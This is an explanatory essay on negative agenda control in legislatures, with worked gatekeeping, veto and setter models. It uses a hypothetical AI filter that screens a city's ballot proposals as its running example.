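# Negative agenda control: how an AI that screens proposals can steer a vote

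## What it means to control an agenda by blocking

Negative agenda control is the power to keep an option from reaching a vote. Political scientists developed the idea mainly to explain the US House of Representatives, where the leaders of the majority party decide which bills the members get to vote on. In the best-known account, *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that a majority party gets much of its influence from blocking bills and less from telling its members how to vote. The same power can exist wherever one body votes and someone else, which may now be a piece of software, decides what it votes on.

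Suppose a city invites residents to submit proposals for a yearly vote. It receives 400, more than most people will read, so it has an AI system screen them and pick 20 for the ballot. Residents choose among those 20, and nobody sees the other 380. The system writes no proposals, casts no vote and cannot order the city to do anything. Such a system is an AI filter, meaning that it only decides which submitted proposals people see or vote on.

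The agenda is the set of options that reach a vote and the order in which they come up. The gatekeeper is whoever decides whether a proposal goes forward, such as a committee chair in the House or the AI filter in the city. The floor is the full body that votes, either the 435 members of the House or the city's residents. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if nothing passes. Cox and McCubbins (2005), in *Modeling Agenda Power*, a chapter of the same book, define agenda power as the ability to influence "what gets voted on, when, and how". Negative agenda power is the ability to keep an option from a vote, and positive agenda power is the ability to put an option of one's own choosing to a vote. The city gave its filter only negative agenda power.

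### Ideal points and the median voter

Suppose one of the 400 proposals would raise the city's annual spending on parks from $3 million to $6 million. Each resident has an ideal point, the amount she likes best, and she likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Take five residents with ideal points of $2, $5, $6, $8 and $9 million. The resident at $6 million is the median voter, since two of the others want less than she does and two want more.

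If anyone may propose any amount, and residents vote by majority rule between two amounts at a time, $6 million beats every other amount. The median voter forms a majority with the two residents below her against any higher amount, and with the two above her against any lower one. This is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. In *Party and Policy in Lineland*, Aldrich, Cox and colleagues list its conditions: single-peaked preferences like these along a single line, majority votes between pairs of options, and an open agenda, meaning that every possible option can be put to a vote at some point.

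A gatekeeper violates the last condition and can leave the other two intact. If the filter drops the parks proposal, the proposal never reaches a vote and spending stays at $3 million, even though four of the five residents would have voted for $6 million.

Whether a gatekeeper benefits from blocking a proposal depends on its ideal point, the policy it most prefers. Suppose the filter chooses as if its ideal point were $4 million. Software may not really have an ideal point, but this assumption is enough for the arithmetic. The status quo is $1 million from that figure and the proposal is $2 million from it, so the gatekeeper does better if the proposal is blocked. The range of status quo policies that a gatekeeper protects in this way is called the blocked interval.

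Blocking can only preserve what already exists, so the gatekeeper ends up with $3 million even though it likes $4 million best. With positive agenda control, it could put $4 million on the ballot against the status quo and forbid amendments, and that proposal would win four votes to one.

### How a House bill dies without a vote

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill reaches a committee in the House. After a member introduces the bill, the Speaker, who presides over the House and leads its majority party, refers it to the committee that handles its subject, on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian.

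Committees receive far more bills than they can study. The chair, always a member of the majority party, picks which ones get a hearing, where invited witnesses comment on the bill, or a markup, where committee members amend the bill and vote on it. A bill can advance without a hearing but rarely advances the usual way without a markup, so a chair who schedules neither normally stops the bill. If a majority of the committee votes to report the bill, it joins a calendar, a list of bills eligible for the floor, but many bills stay there until the two-year Congress ends.

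Majority party leaders then choose which bills to bring up, and how. Most bills that get floor time go through under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments. It requires a two-thirds vote to pass a bill, so it is poorly suited to contested bills. Most other bills need a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill. The Rules Committee writes these, and the majority party holds nine of its thirteen seats. An open rule lets members offer amendments, while a closed rule lets them only accept or reject the bill. The typical special rule today permits only amendments that the committee has specified beforehand, or none. The House votes on the special rule first and takes up the bill only if the rule passes.

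Cox and McCubbins pick out the places along this route where a bill can die without a clear floor vote on the bill itself:

- A committee chair refuses to schedule hearings.
- The committee votes against reporting the bill.
- The Rules Committee declines to grant a special rule.
- The Speaker delays.

The full House does not go on record for or against the policy in any of these cases. A House member can object that a majority could appeal each of these decisions through a series of floor votes, or pull a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, and that a gatekeeper whom a majority can overrule at will has no real power. Cox and McCubbins accept that these procedures exist but deny that they matter much in practice. They compare the objection to the Coase theorem, the result in economics that private bargaining will resolve conflicts over resources if there are no transaction costs.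 Bargaining does have transaction costs, and so does organizing a majority against its own leaders. Cox and McCubbins call this a maintained assumption, and their argument depends on it, because if a majority could appeal easily, blocking would only delay a bill.

Many House bills die for lack of time, not because anyone opposed them, so a bill's death is weak evidence that a gatekeeper disliked it. The same is true of proposals left off the city's ballot, since it has room for only twenty and 380 others have to be cut. What matters is which 380. In the House, though, a blocked bill still has a number, a sponsor and a public text, so any member can find out that it exists. Residents looking at a ballot of twenty proposals have no comparable record to consult.

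The city's residents also have less room to respond to the proposals that get through than House members do under an open rule. Those members can amend a bill to move it toward the median member's position. Residents face a list-only vote, in which they choose among the options shown and cannot add or amend any.

### Why a party blocks

American parties fit older theories of party government poorly. Those theories held that a majority party rules through discipline. It promises a platform, wins the election, and makes its members vote for what it promised. But members of Congress answer to their own districts, so a leader who wants a result away from the chamber's political center has to repeatedly press the party's moderates to vote against their constituents' opinions or their own.

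Cox and McCubbins get around the difficulty by looking at many issues at once. A new House inherits many existing policies, each of which lies to the left or right of what its median member wants. If a Democratic majority blocks every bill that would move policy rightward, but has no influence over how its members vote on the remaining bills, each of those bills moves policy to the median, as the median voter theorem predicts. Every change the House makes is then leftward and supported by a majority of Democrats, even though the party has not changed the outcome of any vote that was held.

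They add that the example overstates their claim. Some status quo policies are so far to the left that even Democrats would like to move them rightward, and some are so far to the right that Republicans would join in moving them left. The party also still needs loyalty on key procedural votes, without which it would lose control of the agenda. In the theory, then, party discipline applies mainly to procedure, and on the merits of bills the leaders mostly seek a few extra votes when the count is close.

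Cox and McCubbins explain why hundreds of ambitious politicians would hand this much power to a few colleagues. They compare a party to a law or accountancy firm, with junior and senior partners who share a name. Voters judge a candidate partly by the party label, so a member can lose her seat because of what colleagues from other states did. All the partners therefore have a stake in the party's reputation, or "brand name", which depends partly on its legislative record. A good record helps the party keep its majority. The senior partners need that majority to keep their committee chairs and the speakership, so they have the strongest reason to protect it.

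On this account, a good record includes old laws kept as well as new laws passed. A bill that passes while most of the majority party opposes it harms the party by changing a policy it wanted to keep and by exposing its divisions. Cox and McCubbins therefore say that holders of agenda-setting offices have a minimum duty not to use those offices to push bills that would pass against the wishes of most of their own party. They quote Dennis Hastert, a Republican Speaker, who said in 2003 that it was not the Speaker's job to speed along legislation that "runs counter to the wishes of the majority of his majority". Speakers can break this norm. On January 1, 2013, a later Republican Speaker, John Boehner, allowed a vote on a tax bill that passed with only 85 of his 241 members in favor.

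Cox and McCubbins had already named this arrangement in an earlier book, *Legislative Leviathan*, which describes majority parties as a kind of "legislative cartel". Buyers in a market run by a cartel can get the goods only from its members. Similarly, anyone who wants a bill scheduled in the House has to go to an officeholder of the majority party. Cox and McCubbins date the House cartel to 1890, when the chamber adopted rules named after Speaker Thomas Reed.

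The cartel works on the agenda and leaves most votes alone because agenda control, once established, is easier to keep using than discipline. Cox and McCubbins argue that both place heavy demands on a party, and that legislatures mix them in different proportions. But the work of agenda control comes mostly at the start, in building up the party's name and the rules and precedents that give the offices their powers. After that, using those powers on any particular bill takes very little effort. Pressuring moderates doesn't get easier in the same way, because each risky vote puts the member who casts it in danger again.

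Somebody has to hold this power because an important bill can pass only if the full chamber spends time on it, and that time is scarce. If every member could claim it freely, the chamber couldn't get through its business. Busy legislatures therefore ration it, and Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority will almost always do the rationing. Residents' attention is similarly scarce in the city, which installed the filter to ration it.

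### Divided parties, united parties

Cox and McCubbins also argue that coalition partners face a trade-off between the right to block proposals and the right to make them, and here they differ from other scholars who think parties matter. If every senior partner can veto, getting anything done takes long negotiation, while if every senior partner can propose, each must live with what the others push through.

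The more a party's members disagree, the more they have to fear from one another's proposals. The standard example is the Democrats between 1937 and 1960, an uneasy alliance of Northerners and Southerners. Members of such a party want strong vetoes, and they value being in the majority largely because it keeps certain subjects off the floor. Members who want similar things have less to fear, so they give up some of their vetoes in exchange for more freedom to propose, which lets the party change policies as well as protect existing ones.

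Cox and McCubbins call negative agenda power "unconditional" because the majority party uses it however much or little its members agree. As the party unites, each partner's veto against her own colleagues weakens, but the party keeps its collective control of the chairs, the Rules Committee and the speakership, because any majority, united or divided, fills those offices with its own people. How much the party can do beyond blocking does vary with its members' agreement.

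### The median voter and the united party as rival explanations

Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist, doubts that any of this is needed. If Republicans vote together because they hold similar opinions, the party label explains nothing. In *Where's the Party?* (1993), Krehbiel therefore counted behavior as partisan only if members' preferences could not account for it. He looked for such behavior in the 99th Congress, in the makeup of standing committees and the choice of conferees, the members who negotiate a final text between the two chambers. He found few significant party effects. In this line of work, outcomes follow the median voter because the two parties' attempts to sway votes are negligible or cancel out, and a floor majority can eventually get what it wants.

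His standard of proof is good, and anyone who claims that a gatekeeper has power should meet it. But the 1993 test addresses the claim about blocking only indirectly. It covers committee appointments in one two-year Congress, and committee membership cannot show which bills never came to the floor.

John Aldrich and David Rohde disagree with Krehbiel. In their theory, conditional party government, members of a party give their leaders more power as they agree more with one another and differ more from the other party. Besides blocking bills, those leaders can bring a bill that suits their party to the floor under a closed rule, which moves the outcome away from the floor median and toward the middle of the majority party.

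The parks example shows how the three accounts differ. In this example, the chamber's median member wants to spend $6 million, the majority party's median member wants $4 million, and the status quo is $3 million.

| Account | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krehbiel | Any member can get a proposal or amendment to a vote | $6 million |
| Cox and McCubbins, blocking only | Leaders see that any bill would end at $6 million under an open rule, and let none through | $3 million |
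| Aldrich and Rohde, united party | Leaders offer $4 million under a closed rule, and the median member prefers it to $3 million | $4 million |

The last row raises the question of why a moderate in the majority party who wants $6 million goes along with the closed rule, when she could vote it down and get her way by amendment. Aldrich and colleagues suggest several reasons. The party may trade across issues, so that she loses on parks and gains on something else. Leaders may also reward her. Aldrich and colleagues cite a study by Jeffery Jenkins and Nathan Monroe in which party leaders gave a disproportionate share of their campaign contributions to members in her position. Or leaders may punish her if she doesn't go along, for instance by denying her a committee seat she wants. All of this takes resources that members have to be willing to supply.

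Cox, McCubbins, Aldrich and Rohde wrote that paper together, and they present their two theories as compatible parts of a single model. The dispute between them is narrower than it once looked. Both sides accept that a majority party's ability to pass new policy depends on how far its members agree, but Cox and McCubbins insist that its ability to block policy does not. Krehbiel disagrees with all four more fundamentally, because he questions whether a gatekeeper can hold out against a floor majority at all.

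Much of this theory is about parties, but the city's filter doesn't belong to one. It has no seat to lose and no party reputation to protect, so it lacks the motive that Cox and McCubbins give for blocking. It also has no moderates to win over, because residents never vote on whether to accept its removals, so it would avoid much of what a party has to give up in order to block proposals. But the arithmetic in the parks example didn't depend on parties. It required only a proposal that most residents would have passed and a gatekeeper that kept it from them. Would a machine with no party have the same power as a gatekeeper, and what would determine which proposals it removes, in place of a party's reputation?

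## The gatekeeping model worked through with numbers

The standard model of gatekeeping represents the gatekeeper as a point on a line and doesn't include parties, so the same algebra applies to a committee chair, a party leadership, or software whose choices follow a consistent pattern. In *Lawmaking and Roll Calls*, Clinton (2007) presents a simple version as a game and treats the solution as well known. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay applied such a model to congressional committees in 1983, and Cox and McCubbins later applied one to majority parties.

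### The game and its solution

The game starts with a status quo at position q. The median voter's ideal point is m and the gatekeeper's is g, and everyone knows all three positions. There are two moves:

1. The gatekeeper allows the floor to act on the policy or refuses. If it refuses, q stays in force.
2. If the gatekeeper allows action, the floor moves the policy to m.

Game theorists solve a game like this backward, starting from the last move. A floor that can amend freely ends at m, because the median voter's preferred policy beats every alternative. The gatekeeper can predict this, so it is choosing between q and m. It blocks the proposal whenever q is closer to g than m is.

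Suppose m lies to the left of g, at a distance of g − m. The policies within that distance of g run from m up to g + (g − m), which is 2g − m. The gatekeeper therefore blocks action exactly when q lies in this range, the blocked interval. At its upper end the gatekeeper is indifferent, and Clinton counts the tie as a refusal.

If m is to the right of g, the interval runs from 2g − m to m. In the parks example, the median resident wanted to spend $6 million and the gatekeeper $4 million, so the gatekeeper would keep any existing budget between $2 million and $6 million.

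The interval is twice as wide as the gap between gatekeeper and median, so a gatekeeper that agrees with the median voter blocks nothing. The text of the bill doesn't affect the result. A bill to raise the parks budget from $3 million to $3.5 million and a bill to raise it to $20 million would both end at $6 million once the floor started amending. The gatekeeper has the same reason to stop either one, because its decision determines whether the floor can reopen the subject.

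### Six policies and one gatekeeper

In this example, the median is at 0, the gatekeeper is at 0.4, and there are six existing policies, each on a separate issue. If the floor acts on a policy, the policy moves to 0, which is 0.4 away from the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper therefore blocks action on any policy less than 0.4 away from it, which means any policy between 0 and 0.8.

| Status quo | Distance from gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's choice | Outcome with an open floor | Outcome with the gatekeeper |
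|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.0 | allows | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | allows | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | blocks | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | blocks | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | blocks | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | allows | 0 | 0 |

With an open floor, all six policies end at 0. The gatekeeper keeps three of them unchanged without writing a bill or changing a vote, which raises the average outcome to about 0.18, a little under halfway from the median to the gatekeeper.

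When the status quo is 0.7, the gatekeeper would rather have 0.4, and the median voter also wants to move left. Both would be better off with any policy between 0.1 and 0.7. But the gatekeeper can't commit the floor to a compromise. Once it allows action, the floor will move the policy to 0, which the gatekeeper likes less than 0.7, so it blocks action and a policy that both of them dislike stays in force. (A gatekeeper that could also veto the amended version would be in a stronger position.) At 0.9, the status quo is so far to the right that the gatekeeper accepts the move to 0, even though that is further left than it wanted.

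### Spreading the policies evenly

Six hand-picked policies could give a misleading average. Carson, Monroe and Robinson, in *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress*, assume instead that status quos lie evenly along the line, and they divide the line into four regions according to what a gatekeeper would do. On the scale used here, with policies running from −1 to 1, the regions look like this:

| Status quo | Share of issues | What happens | Average outcome |
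|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 50% | Floor moves it right, to 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 20% | Gatekeeper blocks | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 20% | Gatekeeper blocks | 0.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 10% | Floor moves it left, to 0 | 0 |

The gatekeeper blocks 40% of the issues. The policies it protects average 0.4 because the blocked interval is centered on the gatekeeper's ideal point. The other 60% of issues end at 0, so the overall average is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

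The same calculation works for other gatekeepers. As long as g is no more than 0.5, the share of issues blocked equals g and the average outcome equals g squared, so doubling the gatekeeper's distance from the median quadruples its effect on the average. A gatekeeper at 0.2, for example, blocks 20% of issues and shifts the average by 0.04. At g = 0.5 the blocked interval covers everything to the right of the median, and the average outcome reaches its maximum of 0.25. A gatekeeper at 0.9 gets the same 0.25, because there are no more existing policies on its side to protect and it can't move any policy past the median.

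If a gatekeeper instead blocked 40% of the issues at random, the surviving policies would lie evenly on both sides of the median, so the average outcome would be 0. Policies would be an average of 0.2 away from what the median voter wants, compared with 0.16 under the gatekeeper at 0.4, but random blocking wouldn't favor either side. Carson and colleagues similarly attribute the majority party's advantage in the House to its choice of which status quos to target, with every bill that reaches the floor still passing at the median. The number of proposals the city's filter removes is therefore a poor measure of bias. The filter could cut 380 of 400 without changing the balance of outcomes, or tilt it by cutting only 20.

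### Why the changes run one way

With an open floor and evenly spread policies, half of all changes move policy right and half move it left. With the gatekeeper at 0.4, the floor still moves the 50% of policies that start to the left of the median, but only the 10% that start beyond 0.8. Five in six changes therefore move policy right, though every change still ends exactly at the median.

These numbers illustrate Cox and McCubbins's argument across many issues. The gatekeeper's influence shows in the overall direction of the changes and in the policies between 0 and 0.8 that never changed. Someone who examined only the bills that passed could reasonably conclude that the gatekeeper had no influence, because each bill was where the median voter wanted it.

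In their simplest illustration, a party blocks every move away from its own side. On this scale, the gatekeeper would protect every policy to the right of 0. It would block 50% of issues, the average outcome would be 0.25, and every change would go right. They make an exception for extreme status quos, and in this model the gatekeeper allows a vote once a policy lies beyond 2g − m, which is 0.8 here. If the floor can act on policies beyond that point, the average falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

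The qualification matters more when more existing policies are extreme. If status quos ran from −2 to 2, the gatekeeper would block only 20% of issues, the average outcome would be 0.08, and about 63% of changes would move policy to the right. If they ran from −0.5 to 0.5, none would lie beyond 0.8 and every change would move policy to the right. The model spreads status quos evenly for simplicity, so 0.16 is not an estimate for any real legislature.

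*Which Way Does Policy Move?* (Cox and McCubbins 2005) reports that since the House adopted Reed's rules, policy has moved mostly left under Democratic Speakers and mostly right under Republican ones, as one would expect from this argument. That pattern alone can't establish that blocking is responsible, because an election that produces a Democratic majority usually moves the House median left as well. More of the existing policies then lie to the right of the median, so even an open floor would make mostly leftward changes.

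After one round, every policy sits either at 0 or inside the blocked interval, and no policy moves again while the median and the gatekeeper stay the same. Suppose the median then moves right, to 0.2. The blocked interval narrows to between 0.2 and 0.6, and the floor moves all the policies at 0 up to 0.2. If the median later returns to 0, those policies stay at 0.2 because they now lie inside the blocked interval. If the median had moved left instead, to −0.2, the interval would have widened to between −0.2 and 1, and no policy would have moved.

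So policy moves with the voters when they move toward the gatekeeper but doesn't change when they move away. In the House, an election that shifts the median can also make the other party the gatekeeper, which works against this one-way effect. The city's filter, by contrast, stays the same until someone changes it.

### Who gains and who loses

Blocking also affects who votes with whom. Two voters split on a bill only if the midpoint between the old policy and the new one falls between their ideal points. When the floor moves a policy from −0.6 to 0, the midpoint is −0.3, and when it moves one from 0.9 to 0, the midpoint is 0.45. Neither falls between the median at 0 and the gatekeeper at 0.4. For that to happen, the old policy would have to lie between 0 and 0.8, and the gatekeeper never allows a vote on those policies. The two therefore vote the same way on every bill that passes. Clinton's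 test of the theory relies on this implication.

If the gatekeeper is the median member of the majority party, at least half of the party supports every bill that passes. When the floor moves a policy right, everyone to the right of the gatekeeper supports the move too, and when the floor moves it left, everyone to the left supports it. Political scientists say a party is rolled when a measure passes although most of the party's members voted against it, which never happens to the majority party in this model.

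Individual members of the party can still lose. Carson and colleagues point out that the gate fully protects only members whose ideal points lie between the floor median and the party median. A member of the same party at 0.7 would vote against moving a policy from 0.9 to 0 and lose, because the gatekeeper at 0.4 prefers 0 to 0.9 and would allow the vote.

Some of the members who never lose a vote are still worse off on policy. A member at 0.1 gains when the gatekeeper protects a policy below 0.2, but she would rather have 0 than anything between 0.2 and 0.8. Averaged over the whole blocked interval, policy is 0.31 away from her ideal point with the gatekeeper and only 0.1 away with an open floor. For a member at 0.3, the average distance is 0.21 with the gatekeeper and 0.3 without. If losses are proportional to distance, a member at about 0.23 does equally well either way.

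Jenkins and Monroe (2012), in *Buying Negative Agenda Control in the U.S. House*, get nearly the same boundary from their formal analysis. Majority-party members in the 30% of the blocked interval nearest the floor median (here, 0 to 0.24) lose on policy from the arrangement. They also find that party leaders gave these moderates extra campaign contributions in proportion to each member's policy loss.

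In the city, a filter that behaved like this gatekeeper would, on average, leave everyone to the left of about 0.23 worse off. They are a majority, since they include the median resident and everyone to her left. Unlike a party's moderates, these residents may not know they have lost anything.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculations so far depend on four assumptions:

- Each issue has a single dimension, such as the size of one budget.
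- The gatekeeper knows what the floor will do.
- The floor can amend freely once the gatekeeper allows action.
- Refusing costs the gatekeeper nothing, and nobody can override it.

Real decisions often involve more than one dimension. Suppose three voters set the budgets for parks and road repair together, and each prefers whichever result is closer, in straight-line distance, to their ideal. Ann wants $2 million for parks and $2 million for roads, Ben wants $8 million and $2 million, and Carla, who is also the gatekeeper, wants $5 million and $8 million. The city now spends $4 million on parks and $6 million on roads.

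Carla would like a bill for $6 million for parks and $7 million for roads. Ben also prefers that bill to the status quo, so it would pass if nobody amended it. But if Carla lets it go forward, Ann and Ben can amend it to $5 million for parks and $3 million for roads. They both prefer the amended version to her bill and to the status quo, so it passes. The amended bill is 5 away from Carla's ideal point, compared with 2.2 for the status quo and 1.4 for her original bill.

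Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, analyze this problem with a similar three-person legislature, and credit Denzau and Mackay with the point that a committee can become worse off by letting a bill out. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a policy that beats all the others, so the gatekeeper usually has no m to compare with the status quo. Some amendments that could pass would help the gatekeeper, and others would hurt it badly. Shepsle and Weingast conclude that the power to keep the gate closed is purely defensive. The gatekeeper can still protect a status quo it likes, but it can no longer use the formula to decide when to allow a vote, and there is no single median from which to measure drift.

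Cox and McCubbins avoid some of this difficulty by treating each issue as its own line. Clinton notes that they describe a space with many dimensions but use a single left-right score for each member when they analyze House votes.

A gatekeeper that misjudges the floor will block the wrong proposals, even on one dimension. Suppose the gatekeeper at 0.4 believes the median is at 0 when it is at 0.3. It blocks action on a policy at 0.7 because it expects the floor to move the policy to 0. The floor would actually have moved it to 0.3, which the gatekeeper much prefers to 0.7.

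Uncertainty can also make a gatekeeper block more. Suppose it thinks the median is equally likely to be at −0.3 or 0.3. If its loss is proportional to distance, its expected loss from allowing a vote is still 0.4, so it blocks the same policies as before. If its loss instead grows with the square of the distance, larger distances count disproportionately. Allowing a vote is then as bad for it as a certain outcome 0.5 away, and the blocked interval widens to between −0.1 and 0.9. It now protects some policies that a floor with its median at 0 would have moved closer to the gatekeeper.

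When voters can amend a bill freely, its original text doesn't affect the gatekeeper's decision. Suppose instead that they can only accept or reject a proposal as written, and return to the policy at 0.7. The gatekeeper will now allow a proposal to move the policy to 0.3, because the median voter will support it and voters can't amend it to move the policy further. It will still block a proposal to move the policy to 0. Its decision now depends on the proposal as well as the status quo, so the blocked interval no longer describes it. The residents' list-only vote is an example. When several proposals address the same subject, the filter can also affect which one wins.

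Blocking a bill can also hurt the gatekeeper. Cox and McCubbins (2005), in *The Costs of Agenda Control*, note that their idealized model leaves this out. They give the example of a bill backed by a president of the other party, which the House majority may face intense public pressure to deal with. Suppose each refusal hurts the gatekeeper as much as a policy loss of 0.1. It then blocks bills only on policies between 0.1 and 0.7, because blocking gained it little near either end of the original interval. With evenly spread policies, the share of issues blocked falls from 40% to 30% and the average outcome from 0.16 to 0.12.

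An override also limits the gatekeeper. Suppose a majority can force a vote, but the effort is as bad for the median voter as a policy loss of 0.5. She accepts any blocked policy closer to her than that and forces a vote on the rest. The policies between 0.5 and 0.8 then move to 0, the gatekeeper successfully blocks only 25% of issues, and the average outcome falls to about 0.06. Even an override that takes this much effort removes more than half of the gatekeeper's effect, because it applies to the blocked policies that the median voter dislikes most. But it works only if she knows that those policies could have come to a vote.

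If overriding the gatekeeper takes no effort and carries no penalty, every policy ends at 0 and the gatekeeper's ideal point has no effect. This is roughly Krehbiel's view of the House, in which the floor median sets the agenda.

The record of the discharge petition counts against taking that view literally. Shepsle and Weingast observed in 1987 that members rarely collected the 218 signatures they needed, and that when they did, the bill almost never became law. They attributed this less to the effort of collecting signatures than to a second chance that committees had to stop a bill after it was discharged. When the House and Senate passed different versions, members of the committees that had handled the bill usually negotiated the final text. This veto over the final bill is a different power from the one in this game.

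## How blocking differs from vetoing, proposing and ordering

A gatekeeper must decide whether to block a bill before the floor amends it, while committee members who negotiate the final text can reject it afterward. Both can keep the status quo in force, but a floor that needs the committee members' consent will take their preferences into account when it writes the bill, which changes the resulting policy.

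### Answering a finished bill

Take the earlier scale, with the median voter at 0, and give a veto to someone at 0.4. The floor now writes a bill first, and the veto holder either accepts it or keeps the status quo. If the status quo is 0.7, the veto holder is 0.3 away from it and accepts any bill between 0.1 and 0.7. The floor can work this out, so it passes 0.1, the acceptable policy closest to the median. (The veto holder is indifferent at exactly 0.1, and the model assumes that it accepts. A bill at 0.11 would break the tie.)

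A gatekeeper at 0.4 left the same policy at 0.7 because it expected the floor to move the policy all the way to 0. With a veto, it can let the floor act, because it can reject a move to 0. The policy then ends at 0.1, which leaves the median voter 0.1 from her ideal point instead of 0.7. The veto holder does exactly as well as the gatekeeper did, since 0.1 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.4. It gains nothing because the floor chose the proposal. If they had bargained to 0.2, both would have been better off than at 0.7.

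A veto and a gate give different results only when the status quo lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Between 0 and 0.4, any move toward the median is a move away from the veto holder, so policy stays where it is under both. Below 0 and above 0.8, the floor moves policy to 0 under both. With status quos spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average outcome is 0.08 under a veto and 0.16 under a gate.

*Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) compared several two-stage procedures and found that gatekeeping is Pareto-inferior to a veto held by the same person. Switching to the veto would make at least one of the gatekeeper and the median voter better off and neither worse off, but other members of the chamber could lose. On this scale, a member at 0.7 loses when policy moves from the status quo of 0.7 to 0.1. Everyone to the left of 0.4 gains, so a majority would still favor the switch.

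### A right that few rulebooks grant

Crombez and his coauthors ask why a body that writes its own rules would create a gatekeeper if a veto serves the gatekeeper equally well and the median voter better. They surveyed governmental institutions and concluded that written gatekeeping rights are "rare or nonexistent", although political scientists routinely include them in their models.

The habit is easy to find in writing about Congress. In *The Bills Reported from Committee*, Cox and McCubbins (2005) quote several scholars who credit committees with gatekeeping power. Shepsle and Weingast call it a power to "veto" proposals, but they describe committees keeping proposals from the floor, which is gatekeeping in the sense used here. Another passage states that a bill "normally" won't reach the full chamber without a committee's approval. The word "normally" suggests a practice rather than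 the right that Crombez and his coauthors were looking for.

Defenders of the gatekeeping model can reply that House leaders don't need a written right to forbid a vote on a bill, because they control the schedule and can leave the bill off it. *The Textbook Congress and the Committee on Rules* (Cox and McCubbins, 2012) describes the Rules Committee of the 1990s as mainly helping the majority's leaders schedule bills.

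Krehbiel himself later modeled, with Fong, a group that can delay policies but can't veto them. In *Limited Obstruction*, Fong and Krehbiel (2018) find that such a group has considerable influence over the agenda as long as passing policies takes time and time is scarce. Suppose a chamber has ten days left and ten bills that need a day each. An opponent who can stretch any bill to three days can't kill any of them, but passing a bill he delays means giving up two others, so the leaders will often drop it. The group that delays in Fong and Krehbiel's model opposes those who decide what passes, so the model supports the point about House leaders only by analogy. Still, if opponents can gain this much from delay, leaders who run the calendar can presumably gain a good deal from it too.

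The reply explains how a House gatekeeper can exist without a written right, but not why members put up with one. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu suggest that a risk-averse majority may give some members extra procedural power because bargaining among equals is too unpredictable. The median member may then uphold the rules even though they bias policy, since abandoning them would bring the unpredictability back. This accounts for unequal procedures in general, but it doesn't explain why a chamber would choose gatekeeping rather than a veto.

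Scarce time could explain that choice. A veto holder acts only after the floor has debated and amended a bill, while a gatekeeper can block the bill before the floor spends time on it. The city in the running example wanted to save its residents time, and a veto over winning proposals would have left them to read all 400 submissions. Its written instruction to pick 20 also gives the AI filter the kind of codified gatekeeping right that Crombez and his coauthors could hardly find in government.

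### Making the offer

The filter would be much more powerful if it could write proposals. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this kind of positive agenda control. An official, called the setter, makes one offer, which voters can accept or reject but not change. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The setter is someone like a school superintendent, who believes in the service and wants the largest budget that voters will approve.

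Suppose the official who runs the city's parks is such a setter. The five residents from the first example want to spend $2, $5, $6, $8 and $9 million, and the official needs three votes. The median resident, at $6 million, will accept any budget no further from $6 million than the fallback is. (Romer and Rosenthal also count a tie as a yes.) The official can get $7 million if the fallback is $5 million, $9 million if it is $3 million, and $12 million if it is zero. The further the fallback is below $6 million, the larger the budget she can get. If the fallback is $6 million or more, she can't get an increase.

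Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters may be better off if the official can raise some taxes without asking them. If she can spend $5 million without a vote, the city ends up with a parks budget of $7 million. If residents insist on approving every dollar, rejecting her proposal leaves no parks budget, so she can get them to approve $12 million, even though all five would prefer $7 million.

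They saw a possible test in Oregon, where voters had to approve a school district's budget each year if it exceeded a legal limit. The limit started from a figure related to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Limits varied widely between districts and didn't depend on current spending, so a researcher could compare districts with high and low fallbacks.

A setter with a moderate ideal point does not push policy past that point. If the setter is at 0.4 and the status quo is at −0.2, the median voter accepts anything between −0.2 and 0.2, so the setter proposes 0.2, which passes. With a gatekeeper at 0.4, the same status quo moved to 0. The table shows what each power achieves for someone at 0.4 with the six status quos from the previous section.

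| Status quo | Outcome with a veto | Outcome with a gate | Outcome with a setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With evenly spread status quos, the setter raises the average outcome to 0.32, twice the gatekeeper's 0.16. The ratio is larger for someone closer to the median. A gatekeeper at 0.2 shifts the average by only 0.04, but a setter there shifts it by 0.18, nearly all the way to its own position. In this model, a slight bias therefore does little harm in a system that only screens proposals, but it would pass almost entirely into policy in a system that writes the only proposal on the ballot.

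These figures assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences and faces no rival proposals, and that there is only one vote, with full turnout. Rosenthal (2012) later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A setter who overestimates what voters will accept loses the vote and gets the fallback.

The setter also depends on a closed rule, because members could otherwise amend 0.2 to 0. The House now often adopts one. In 2025 the Rules Committee allowed no amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members’ Power to Change Bills*. The committee issued 95 closed rules that year, compared with a record 115 in the entire previous two-year Congress. It also blocked about 80% of the amendments members submitted, up from about 68% in the previous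 Congress and 54% under Democratic Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The last fully open rule was in 2014.

Some of the 84% arises because members sometimes submit no amendments, or no relevant ones, and because some measures can't be amended at all. The figure also leaves out the many bills that pass under suspension of the rules. Even so, the gatekeeping model's assumption that members can freely amend whatever reaches them fits few contested bills in today's House. House leaders can both block bills and offer ones that nobody may change, so when policy ends up where they want it, blocking may not be the reason.

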